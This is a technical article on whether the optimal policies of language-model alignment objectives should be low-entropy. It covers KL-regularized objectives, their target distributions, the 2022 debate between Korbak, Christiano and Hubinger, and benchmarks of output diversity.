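# Low-entropy assumptions about optimal language policies in alignment objectives

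## What a policy, its entropy and a low-entropy assumption are

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. This repeats until a special token ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Alignment training shifts these probabilities towards responses that people want, and the alignment objective is the formula that this training maximizes.

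Much of the mathematics behind alignment objectives comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. In this field, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For text generation, *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Appending the token to the text gives the next situation. The policy is then the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of response y to prompt x is usually written π(y|x).

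The mathematics came with an expectation that the best policy is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation. That seems right for "What is 17 times 23?" but not for "Write a poem about rain". A low-entropy assumption is the premise that the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one response or very few. This assumption is explicit in some derivations of alignment objectives and implicit in others, where it is part of a step that looks harmless.

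### Rewards, the reference model and β

One kind of reward comes from human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The scores are real numbers, so two responses rarely get exactly the same score.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check and is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and gave a response a reward of 1 if its boxed final answer matched the known answer. Ties are normal with this kind of reward because every correct response earns the same 1. A prompt's valid set is all the responses to it that count as correct or good enough.

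Training starts from a model that can already write, the reference model, and the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from it. In the form that Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy. The KL term measures the policy's distance from the reference model, and β, the regularization strength, is the weight on that term. When β is small, reward dominates, and at β = 0 the objective is just expected reward. Some teams train with β = 0, including Fu and colleagues, who did so in all their runs and relied on a limit on the size of each update to keep the policy from collapsing.

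### Entropy and the two KL divergences

Entropy is a number for how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln p(y)$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A distribution that spreads its probability equally over n responses has entropy ln n. A point mass, which puts all its probability on one response, has entropy 0.

Suppose the prompt asks for one of the four moons of Jupiter that Galileo discovered, and the model replies with only a name. Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto are equally good answers, so each gets a reward of 1. Titan, a moon of Saturn, gets 0. The table compares four policies. In its last two columns, the target distribution gives each of the four correct names a probability of one quarter.

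| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy (nats per response) | KL from policy to target | KL from target to policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter on each valid name | 1 | 1.39 (ln 4) | 0 | 0 |
| 97% on Io, 1% on each other valid name | 1 | 0.17 | 1.22 | 2.08 |
| Point mass on Io | 1 | 0 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Half on Titan, one eighth on each valid name | 0.5 | 1.39 | infinite | 0.69 |

The top three policies earn the same reward, although their entropies range from ln 4 down to 0. The bottom policy has the same entropy as the top one but is wrong half the time. Entropy measures only how spread out a policy's probabilities are. Fu and colleagues object to using it as a measure of useful exploration because wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, so a model can gain entropy by making more varied mistakes.

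The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. Reverse KL goes from policy to target, with the policy as p, and forward KL goes from target to policy. The point mass on Io misses three quarters of the target, yet its reverse KL is only 1.39. Its forward KL is infinite because the policy gives probability zero to names the target includes. For the policy that sometimes answers Titan, reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is finite. A divergence is mode-seeking if it is lenient about missing parts of the target but heavily penalizes probability placed outside it, and reverse KL is the standard example. The penalty in the objective above is also a reverse KL, with the reference model as the target.

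Entropy over responses is often confused with entropy over answers, but one answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might choose with equal probability among twenty phrasings of "Canberra". Its entropy over responses is then ln 20, about 3 nats, while its entropy over answers is 0. If the moon question also allowed twenty equally likely phrasings of each name, the response entropy would be ln 80, about 4.38 nats, of which only 1.39 would come from the choice of moon. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* separates the two by sampling several responses to a question and putting two of them in the same cluster when each entails the other. It then computes entropy over the clusters, so that different wordings of the same answer don't add to the total.

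The other distinction is between entropy per token and entropy per whole response. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) uses "policy entropy" for the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over tokens, responses and prompts. The entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of those next-token entropies, so it can be large for long responses even when the average per token is small. A policy that averages 0.05 nats per token looks almost deterministic, but over 1,000 tokens its entropy is 50 nats, the same as that of a uniform choice among roughly 5 × 10²¹ responses. The claim that a policy "has low entropy" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which quantity they mean.

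### Why classical theory expects a deterministic optimum

For a fixed prompt, and without a penalty term, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(y)$$

This is a weighted average of the rewards, linear in the probabilities. It cannot exceed the highest reward, and a policy that puts all its probability on one highest-reward response reaches that value. So if a highest reward exists, at least one policy that maximizes the average is a point mass.

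When a task has several steps, the probabilities of successive actions multiply, so the expected return is no longer linear in them. It is linear in the occupancy measure, which records how often, on average, a policy is in each situation and takes each action there. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this to turn the problem into a linear program. A linear function on a region with flat sides has a maximum at one of the corners, and the corners here correspond to deterministic policies. The survey also gives the textbook theorem that if an optimal policy exists, a deterministic optimal policy exists.

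In many of the problems for which people developed this theory, making a policy deterministic reduces variety only a little. A backgammon player with a fixed rule for every position still plays a different game each time, because the dice rolls and the opponent's moves vary. But in Xu's framing of text generation, the next situation is just the text so far plus the chosen token, so a deterministic policy returns the same response to the same prompt every time.

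The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, but not that all of them are. When several responses tie for the highest reward, most optimal policies are not deterministic, because any distribution over the tied responses is optimal. This is why the top three rows of the table score the same. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) proves that when an objective rewards only correctness, the entropy of an optimal policy can be anything from zero to the logarithm of the number of valid responses. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when many policies are optimal, the properties of "an optimal policy" are ambiguous, apart from its expected value. Entropy is one of these ambiguous properties.

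It is easy to mistake a proof that a deterministic optimal policy exists for a proof that every optimal policy is deterministic. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves that a one-step objective is linear and that a deterministic distribution attains its maximum, then concludes that optimizing without regularization "inevitably leads to deterministic policies". The lemmas do not prove that this is inevitable. The conclusion may still hold in that paper's own setting, where the reward is a log-probability and exact ties are rare, but the argument needs the added premise that there are no ties. A proof in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) uses "any deterministic optimal policy" as a point of comparison, which is sound because the step needs only one such policy to exist.

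Real-valued rewards make the matter worse because a tiny difference in reward can determine the optimum. If a reward model scores Io at 1.001 and the other three moons at 1.000, the unique optimum is a point mass on Io, although the uniform policy gives up only 0.00075 of expected reward and no human judge would care. If the extra 0.001 goes to Europa instead, the optimum jumps there. Xu proves that such jumps occur wherever actions tie, and that choosing uniformly among the tied actions does not prevent them. With four tied actions, an arbitrarily small change in reward can move three quarters of the probability. A deterministic optimum may therefore reflect noise in the reward model rather than anything about the task.

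### Three versions of the low-entropy assumption

A low-entropy assumption can be any of three claims, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

The strictest claim is that the exact maximizer of an objective is a point mass, which can be settled by mathematics alone. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) supposes "for simplicity" that there is a single optimal policy, and then describes it as giving probability 1 to one action. That is correct when the objective has no entropy or KL term and there is a unique best action. If either condition fails, the optimum need not be a point mass. For instance, when the KL weight β is above zero, the standard objective has a stochastic optimum, which is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. These two conditions are worth checking first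 when choosing an objective for a task with many valid answers, since a method that relies on them may do nothing to preserve more than one good answer.

A weaker claim is that the entropy term is small enough to drop. Nachum and colleagues add to the expected reward an entropy bonus with weight τ, a temperature, which does for entropy what β does for closeness to the reference model. The value of a situation then changes from the largest return available to a smoothed maximum:

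$$V = \tau \ln \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here Q(a) is the value of taking action a. As τ goes to zero, V approaches the ordinary maximum, which is the limit people have in mind when they drop the entropy term. If the four moons were the only possible replies, V would be 1 + τ ln 4. At τ = 0.01 the bonus is 0.014, which is small enough to neglect. For a long response with 50 nats of entropy, the same τ gives a bonus of 0.5, half the value of a correct answer. The size of the error depends on τ times the entropy of the whole response, so it can be large even when the entropy per token is low.

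But even a negligible entropy term can determine which policy is optimal. For any τ above zero, the best policy gives the four moons equal probability, while at τ = 0 every split among them is equally good. Jhaveri and colleagues show the same for a KL penalty to a reference policy, where any positive weight leaves exactly one optimum. Dropping the term may be a fine approximation for calculating the value, but it is a poor one for describing the policy. A reader judging an objective therefore has to check which of the two the next step of the derivation uses.

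The remaining claim is that the trained policy will be nearly deterministic. This is a prediction about where training ends, so only experiments can test it. Fu and colleagues observe that in training with group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm for verifiable rewards, entropy often falls as the model converges. Yet they also find that the reward-only objective permits a point mass on one correct answer without forcing training towards it. A policy can therefore narrow even when the optimum doesn't require it. The reverse is also possible, since a short training run can leave plenty of entropy in a policy whose objective has a point-mass optimum. Choosing an objective with a diverse optimum therefore doesn't guarantee a diverse model, and a measured loss of diversity in a trained model doesn't by itself show that the objective is at fault.

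## Deciding whether a task calls for one answer or many

Before examining a derivation, it helps to settle what the task needs. Most tasks have a part that must stay the same from one response to the next and a part that may change. The answer to "What is 17 times 23?" is always 391, but the working can take several forms. Four questions separate the fixed part from the free part:

1. Do the valid answers differ in substance or only in wording?
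2. Will anyone see more than one sample?
3. Do people disagree about which answer is best?
4. Does variation itself do harm?

### How to answer the four questions

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different in substance only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this test, two stories with the same plot but different character names are one answer. What a user would benefit from depends on the task, so *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight types and defines a real difference for each. A mathematics problem can have different solution strategies but only one result. Two riddles differ if their creative elements do, and two pieces of advice differ if they take different views.

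Software often compares texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but these are a poor guide to whether two responses differ in substance. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs still had an embedding similarity above 0.8, the level that Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had treated as a sign of repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*. In a small study by Jain and colleagues, 22 people labelled 105 pairs of responses as the same or different. Judgments by language models given the task type had correlations of 0.90 or more with those labels. An embedding measure reached about 0.8 overall and only 0.43 on questions with one correct answer. Anyone choosing an objective should write down what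 counts as a different answer before measuring how many a model gives.

A person who sees only one response can judge its quality but not its variety. Variety matters when the person asks again, when software draws several attempts and keeps the best, or when many people ask the same model the same question. The last case is easy to overlook because no single user sees the repetition. Zhang and colleagues use the example of the best car to buy in 2023. One person would probably give the same answer every time, while a population would name many cars. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a model should resemble the person or the population.

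Disagreement is a sign that a task has several good answers only if it would remain after people checked the facts. Checking the arithmetic settles a disagreement about a sum, but two people who prefer different poems may both be right. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each example in a set of responses to open-ended questions, and the judges often disagreed about which of two responses was better.

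Variation can do harm even when every answer is acceptable. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, an AI agent that takes different steps on each run is harder to audit for compliance, and inconsistent approvals or denials erode trust. One way to measure this harm is pass^k, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines as the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. On factual questions, variation can also lead to inaccurate answers, and Jain and colleagues warn that a model pushed to vary its answers about history could misrepresent what happened.

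### Five tasks compared

| Task | How valid answers differ | When several samples matter | Disagreement about the best | Harm from variation | What to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic result | Wording only | Only to catch errors | None | Any other number is wrong | One answer |
| Proof | Method | When early attempts may fail | Some, over style | None if every proof is correct | One conclusion, several methods |
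| Poem | Almost everything | When a user asks again or many users ask | A lot | Little | Many answers |
| Contested moral question | Verdict and reasons | When many users ask | A lot | Asking twice may bring opposite advice | Several views, preferably in one response |
| Refusal of a dangerous request | Wording only | When someone keeps retrying | Little | One lapse is enough | One decision |

For the refusal, the entropy of the decision matters, not the entropy of the whole response. A model can phrase a refusal in a hundred different ways without any loss of safety. But if it refuses only 99% of the time, a person who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The entropy of that decision is just 0.056 nats, so a model can fail seriously even when its decision entropy looks negligible.

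Contested moral questions are harder. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gathered 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they acted wrongly. They grouped the dilemmas by level of agreement, from an even split to near unanimity. The groups were similar in size, so large dissenting minorities were common, at least among the forum's users. Models reproduced the human split only where most people agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, and models often gave one verdict almost every time.

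A policy could match the human split by choosing its verdict at random in the right proportions. That would be useful for simulating an opinion survey, but a person who wanted advice would get something like a coin toss. A response that gives both positions and the reasons for each serves that person better, and a policy can give such a response every time. A policy with low entropy over responses can therefore represent several views. The range of reasons also matters. Russo and colleagues found that the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in the models' reasons but 35.2% of those in people's. Such questions also pose a problem for preference training, which must combine divided judgments into a single reward.

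### The 2022 dispute

In 2022, alignment researchers argued about whether a language model should become deterministic. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treated the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. Tomasz Korbak then went further in an online post about the paper. He wrote that a reinforcement learning policy should choose the best action, but a language model is a generative model and should capture a varied distribution. Even if the reward expressed human preferences perfectly and one response scored highest, he argued, the model should not produce only that response.

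Korbak's main example was a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences qualify, and a second "Paris" earns nothing extra. Training nevertheless produced a policy with very low entropy that repeated the word as often as it could. This result is evidence about where training ends up, but it doesn't show that the objective required the collapse, because every text containing "Paris" is equally optimal. It also doesn't bear on tasks with a single best response. One commenter objected on similar grounds that collapse onto a bad output is a different problem from collapse onto the best output, and that Korbak had justified concern only about the bad one.

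A die roll supports Korbak's view better. If a user asks for a roll of an imaginary 20-sided die, every whole number from 1 to 20 is a valid response, so a policy that always returns 17 gets the maximum reward for validity. That policy is still wrong because the user wants each number to be equally likely, which is a property of the distribution and can't be checked from a single response.

Paul Christiano, one of the developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, agreed with much of the post but disputed its view of determinism. He replied that, in practice, training should often aim for a policy with zero entropy. He argued that the optimal action is not random and that the model should give whatever output looks best given its beliefs. If someone wants ten diverse samples, the reward should explicitly favor diversity, since staying close to web text is not an especially good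 way to get it. Christiano instead valued the KL penalty because it keeps the model exploring and slows the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

Christiano's argument holds for one attempt at a problem with a right answer. Suppose a model believes that the answer is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Always answering A succeeds 60% of the time, while answering A and B in proportion to those beliefs succeeds 52%.

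Christiano himself raised an exception, which is repeated sampling without memory. Suppose the same model gets two attempts, neither of which can take account of the other, and one success is enough. If it answers A with probability q each time, its chance of success is

$$0.6\,[1-(1-q)^2] + 0.4\,[1-q^2]$$

The chance of success is highest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.76. Always answering A still gives 0.6. With memory, the model could answer A and then B, and would succeed every time without any randomness. So the model needs a random policy because it lacks memory, and a reward for at least one correct attempt is enough to produce such a policy.

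Putting diversity into the reward means scoring several responses together, whereas standard training scores each response separately. Separate scoring can permit variety through ties, but without a penalty term it can never make a varied policy the only optimum. Christiano also thought that sampling without memory was a minority of language model use. If "use" includes separate people asking the same thing, sampling without memory is very common, because one user's conversation normally has no record of another's. This doesn't matter for arithmetic questions, but it affects whether everyone who asks for a car recommendation hears about the same car.

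Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagreed with Christiano and defended staying close to the original distribution, partly because feedback is flawed. He wrote that Christiano probably expected people to learn to give good feedback even on something as complex as telling the truth, but that he himself did not. If feedback stays unreliable, a model that maximizes it will exploit its errors, and staying close to existing data limits the damage. Korbak similarly replied that a reward model has an easier task if it only has to judge text resembling human writing, rather than all possible text.

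Flawed feedback is a good reason to keep a policy close to the reference model, but closeness doesn't guarantee variety. If the policy puts all its probability on one response y, its KL divergence from the reference model is −ln π_ref(y|x). In the example of Jupiter's moons, always answering Io gives a divergence of 1.39 nats if the reference model spreads its probability evenly over the four moons, but only 0.03 nats if it already gives Io 97%. The KL penalty does little to prevent collapse in the second case, so a task that needs an even spread may need more than a KL penalty.

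Hubinger's other reason was that if the aim is a model that predicts the world well, feedback should select part of the original distribution without changing the proportions within it. If the reward only marks responses as valid or invalid, the result is the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on giving a valid response. A predictive model needs variety to be accurate because, for example, predicting which car the next person will recommend requires giving each car the right probability. In later work, Hubinger and his co-authors allowed that some mode collapse might be desirable for safety, because a model that spreads its probability widely may often say things no human would say.

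Other participants thought the two sides had different systems in mind. One asked about a model that queries a search engine or holds a conversation, where each output affects what the model sees next. Korbak agreed that such a model should arguably take the single best action in each situation, and that closeness to human text might then be only a means to an end. For a system that serves as a store of human knowledge, he thought closeness might be valuable in itself. Another commenter contrasted forecasting the weather, where a spread of probabilities is appropriate, with finding the shortest path through a maze, where one path is better than several. The weather example is less clear, because a forecaster can express uncertainty by reporting a 70% chance of rain every time, without choosing its response at random.

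The distinction between decision-makers and generative models applies better to tasks than to whole systems, since one assistant may issue a search query and write a story in the same conversation. Christiano's argument then applies to the arithmetic result and the refusal, and Korbak's applies to the die roll and the poem. Korbak's reason, that a language model is by nature a generative model, is weaker than the fact that these tasks need variety. Hubinger's argument from flawed feedback applies wherever the reward is unreliable, whether or not the task has many answers.

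Jacob Hilton suggested that the choice of method might matter little in practice. He expected any method that raised reward and controlled the size of the policy change to work, as long as that change was small. That was a reasonable view in 2022, but training now changes the policy much more. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models with verifiable rewards under five recipes, one of them with a KL penalty. Accuracy dropped abruptly late in training under all five.

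### How varied good answers are

Estimates of how many real prompts have several good answers differ widely. Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English questions that users had put to GPT-4 from the public WildChat collection. After a language model sorted and revised them, they had 26,070 open-ended questions and 8,817 closed ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the vast majority of prompts in the same collection do not allow multiple valid answers. The two teams used different criteria. Zhang and colleagues left out requests for code and for rewriting a given text, while Jiang and colleagues counted explanations of concepts as open-ended, though two good explanations may differ only in presentation. Neither estimate can safely replace applying the four questions to the prompts at hand.

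Human answers give more direct evidence. Eight of the NoveltyBench researchers each answered 100 prompts. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o responses printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, they gave seven different names. The researchers regard this as roughly a lower bound on human variety, since all eight belonged to one institution. They had also picked the prompts to have several answers, so the data cannot show how common such prompts are. Schaeffer and colleagues criticize the study by Jiang and colleagues for having no comparable human answers. Without such answers, nobody can say how much of the similarity between model responses comes from the prompt.

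*What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) compared human responses across four tasks. The data included ten additional translations for each of 500 sentences and at least five stories for each of 759 prompts. People varied little when translating or simplifying a sentence, because the source fixes the content. They varied most when replying in a conversation, although some of that may be because the same person often wrote several replies to one conversation. Stories differed in content but shared much of their sentence structure. The models in the study, all much older than today's assistants, varied more than people did in stories and conversation. Comparing a model's answers with people's can therefore also show when its policy has too much entropy.

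In mathematics, the variety is in how a problem is solved. Huang and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to list distinct solution methods for 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They used the smallest number it gave for any problem, four, which keeps a few problems with unusually many methods from inflating the estimate. The estimate could still be too high if the model counted minor variants as separate methods or listed methods that don't work. Collected solutions are stronger evidence. The dataset in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) includes several high-quality solutions for each problem, with problems ranging from middle school to Olympiad level.

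For some scientific problems, the valid answers can be counted exactly. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents three kinds of problems in which several hypotheses fit the same observations, and it lists every hypothesis that fits. In the first kind, the model is told which parts of a network respond when each part is disturbed, and it proposes a diagram of causes. In the second, the model is given a top view showing which squares of a grid hold blocks, and it proposes the height of each stack. If three squares are occupied and each holds one to three blocks, 27 structures are possible. In the third, the model proposes logical rules that link the traits of parents and offspring.

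The number of valid answers depends on how much evidence the prompt contains. Chen and colleagues also used real data on six yeast genes, and fewer hypotheses fit as they added the results of disabling pairs of genes. Questions on the same topic can therefore have many valid answers or close to one, depending on the evidence given.

HypoSpace scores a model's proposals on three measures. Validity is the share that fit the observations, uniqueness is the share that do not repeat earlier ones, and recovery is the share of the valid set that the model finds. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, three leading models of 2025, recovered at least 95% of the smaller sets of causal diagrams and block structures. On a set of 160 diagrams, every proposal they made was valid, so a test of correctness alone would have given them a perfect score, but they recovered only 58% to 72% of the set.

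These recovery figures are weaker evidence about entropy than they appear. The number of proposals usually equalled the size of the valid set. If a model drew 160 times independently from a uniform distribution over 160 diagrams, it would recover only about 63% of them on average, because some draws would repeat. Chen and colleagues describe the samples as independent, but they also show the model its earlier proposals at each step. Without that, recovery near 100% would be very unlikely. HypoSpace therefore measures how well a model completes a list when it can see what it has already proposed. A model could do well with a nearly deterministic policy that always names the next missing hypothesis, and that policy would give every new user the same first answer.

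## Working out which distribution an objective rewards

An objective's target distribution is the one that would maximize it if the model could represent any distribution. Comparing the target with what a task needs shows, without any training, whether the objective itself is at fault. For the standard objective, a few lines of algebra give the target exactly.

### From the objective to its optimum

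Suppose the reference model answers the question about Jupiter's moons with Io 40% of the time, Europa 20%, Ganymede 16%, Callisto 4% and, wrongly, Titan 20%. The rewards are still 0 for Titan and 1 for the other four names. If the objective is expected reward alone, all policies that never answer Titan score the same, and Dymetman describes the objective as flat over them. The objective therefore has no single target, and the policy that training reaches depends on the starting point and the algorithm.

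The KL penalty breaks the tie. Written out in full, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to 1. Dividing the denominator by its sum, Z, turns it into a distribution:

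$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting π* into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

β ln Z is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) lists the conditions for this result: β is positive, Z is positive and finite, and the expected rewards and divergences are finite. Z meets its conditions as long as rewards have an upper limit.

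The identity holds for every policy, including suboptimal ones, so maximizing J over the policies that a particular network can represent is the same as finding the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the gradients also match, up to a factor of −β. Maximizing reward under this penalty therefore trains the policy to match π*, and anyone choosing the objective should ask whether π* is worth matching.

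### The odds between two responses

Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real model. It cancels when we compare two responses:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their odds in the target distribution for a given β depend only on their reward gap and grow exponentially with it. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the odds are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001, which they describe as common, and the same gap then gives odds above 10^43 to 1.

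Because only the ratio of reward to β appears in the formula, a value of β can only be interpreted alongside the reward scale. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. To keep the odds between two responses that start out equally likely below 10 to 1, β must be at least the reward gap divided by 2.3. The penalty also limits how much noise in a reward model can shift the optimum. At β = 0, an extra 0.001 of reward can move all the probability to one response, but at β = 0.01 it changes even odds only to about 1.1 to 1.

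If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero, so the odds in the target equal the odds in the reference model at every β. A valid answer that is ten times rarer than another in the reference model stays ten times rarer in the target, even if the penalty is weakened.

The table shows both effects for the moon question. In the last three columns, a reward model scores Callisto at 1.1 and the other valid names at 1.

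| Reply | Reference | Equal rewards, β = 0.5 | Equal rewards, β = 0.1 | Callisto 1.1, β = 0.1 | Callisto 1.1, β = 0.0434 | Callisto 1.1, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Io | 40% | 48.4% | 50.0% | 46.0% | 34.5% | 0.05% |
| Europa | 20% | 24.2% | 25.0% | 23.0% | 17.2% | 0.02% |
| Ganymede | 16% | 19.3% | 20.0% | 18.4% | 13.8% | 0.02% |
| Callisto | 4% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 34.5% | 99.9% |
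| Titan | 20% | 3.3% | 0.001% | 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Entropy (nats per response) | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.01 |

When a rarer response has the higher reward, the two terms of the formula pull in opposite directions and cancel at one value of β:

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

For Callisto and Io, this value is 0.1 / ln 10, or about 0.0434. Above it Io is more likely, and below it Callisto is. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, where the two best regions had rewards of 0.75 and 1. The formula gives a crossing point of β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched from the more likely region to the higher-reward one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Entropy in the last three columns rises slightly before it collapses, so a smaller β doesn't always mean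 a narrower target.

An entropy bonus does change the odds between equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the target when the objective also contains η times the policy's entropy:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}\right)$$

With η equal to β, odds of 10 to 1 between two valid answers shrink to √10 to 1, or about 3.2 to 1. But the bonus flattens the reference model's probabilities over all strings of tokens, and most of those strings are gibberish that the reference model rightly makes very unlikely. With no KL penalty, strings with the same reward have the same probability under the target, so only the reward can make gibberish unlikely.

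### Right-or-wrong rewards and the filtered model

With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, the target has a simple form. Let A be the probability that the reference model gives a valid response. The exponential multiplies the weight of every valid response by e^(1/β) and leaves the invalid ones unchanged, so the target is valid with probability

$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

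The target keeps the reference model's proportions among valid responses, which makes it a mixture. With probability μ it draws from the filtered model, and otherwise it draws from the reference model's invalid responses. So β determines how often the target's responses are valid, but not how varied the valid ones are.

As β falls towards zero, μ approaches 1 and the target approaches the filtered model. Dymetman also proves that the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any distribution that produces only valid responses. That divergence is −ln A, or 2.3 nats per response if 10% of the reference model's responses are valid.

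The filtered model scores higher than every other always-valid policy at any positive β, but its lead is proportional to β and disappears at β = 0. In the moon example, it beats "always Io" by 0.69β, which is 0.0069 at β = 0.01.

Turning the formula around gives the β needed for a chosen validity:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln\frac{1-A}{A}}$$

For 90% validity, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If it is right 90% of the time, any finite β gives more than 90% validity. The same β therefore produces different validity on different prompts. The value that gives 90% where the reference model is right half the time gives only about 50% where it is right 10% of the time. Dymetman suggests choosing μ instead, estimating A from a batch of reference samples and calculating β from the two.

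Teams often use much smaller values of β than these. At β = 0.05, samples from the target distribution are valid 99.8% of the time, even on a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts. If a model trained at that β still fails on such a problem, the target distribution isn't the cause.

Group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm, departs slightly from these formulas by dividing each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, as *Evolving Language Models without Labels* describes. This widens the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 to about 2 if the policy succeeds half the time, and to about 10 if it succeeds 1% of the time. The effective β therefore changes as the policy improves. But right answers in the same group still get identical rewards, so the rewards don't favor changing their relative odds.

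Reverse KL can't be used to train a policy directly towards the filtered model. A language model normally gives a nonzero probability to every string, including those the filtered model rules out, so its reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite. This is true of good and bad policies alike, so reverse KL can't rank them. Dymetman calls this a structural impossibility that no choice of β can fix.

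Although the infinity makes this measure useless, policies can still come very close to the filtered model by other measures. For example, the target at a small positive β differs from the filtered model only by a small amount of probability on mistakes. *MaD-RL* (2026) avoids a similar problem by adding a small ε to its target distribution when training with reverse KL. Another option is forward KL, from the filtered model to the policy. It averages only over valid responses, so it is usable whenever the policy gives all of them some probability.

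### Whether the target is already collapsed

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that when a model loses diversity, the target distribution is often already collapsed, although people usually blame the training algorithm. Even perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would then produce a narrow policy. The paper describes two common settings where this happens: when β is small and rewards vary, and when rewards are equal but reference probabilities are very unequal.

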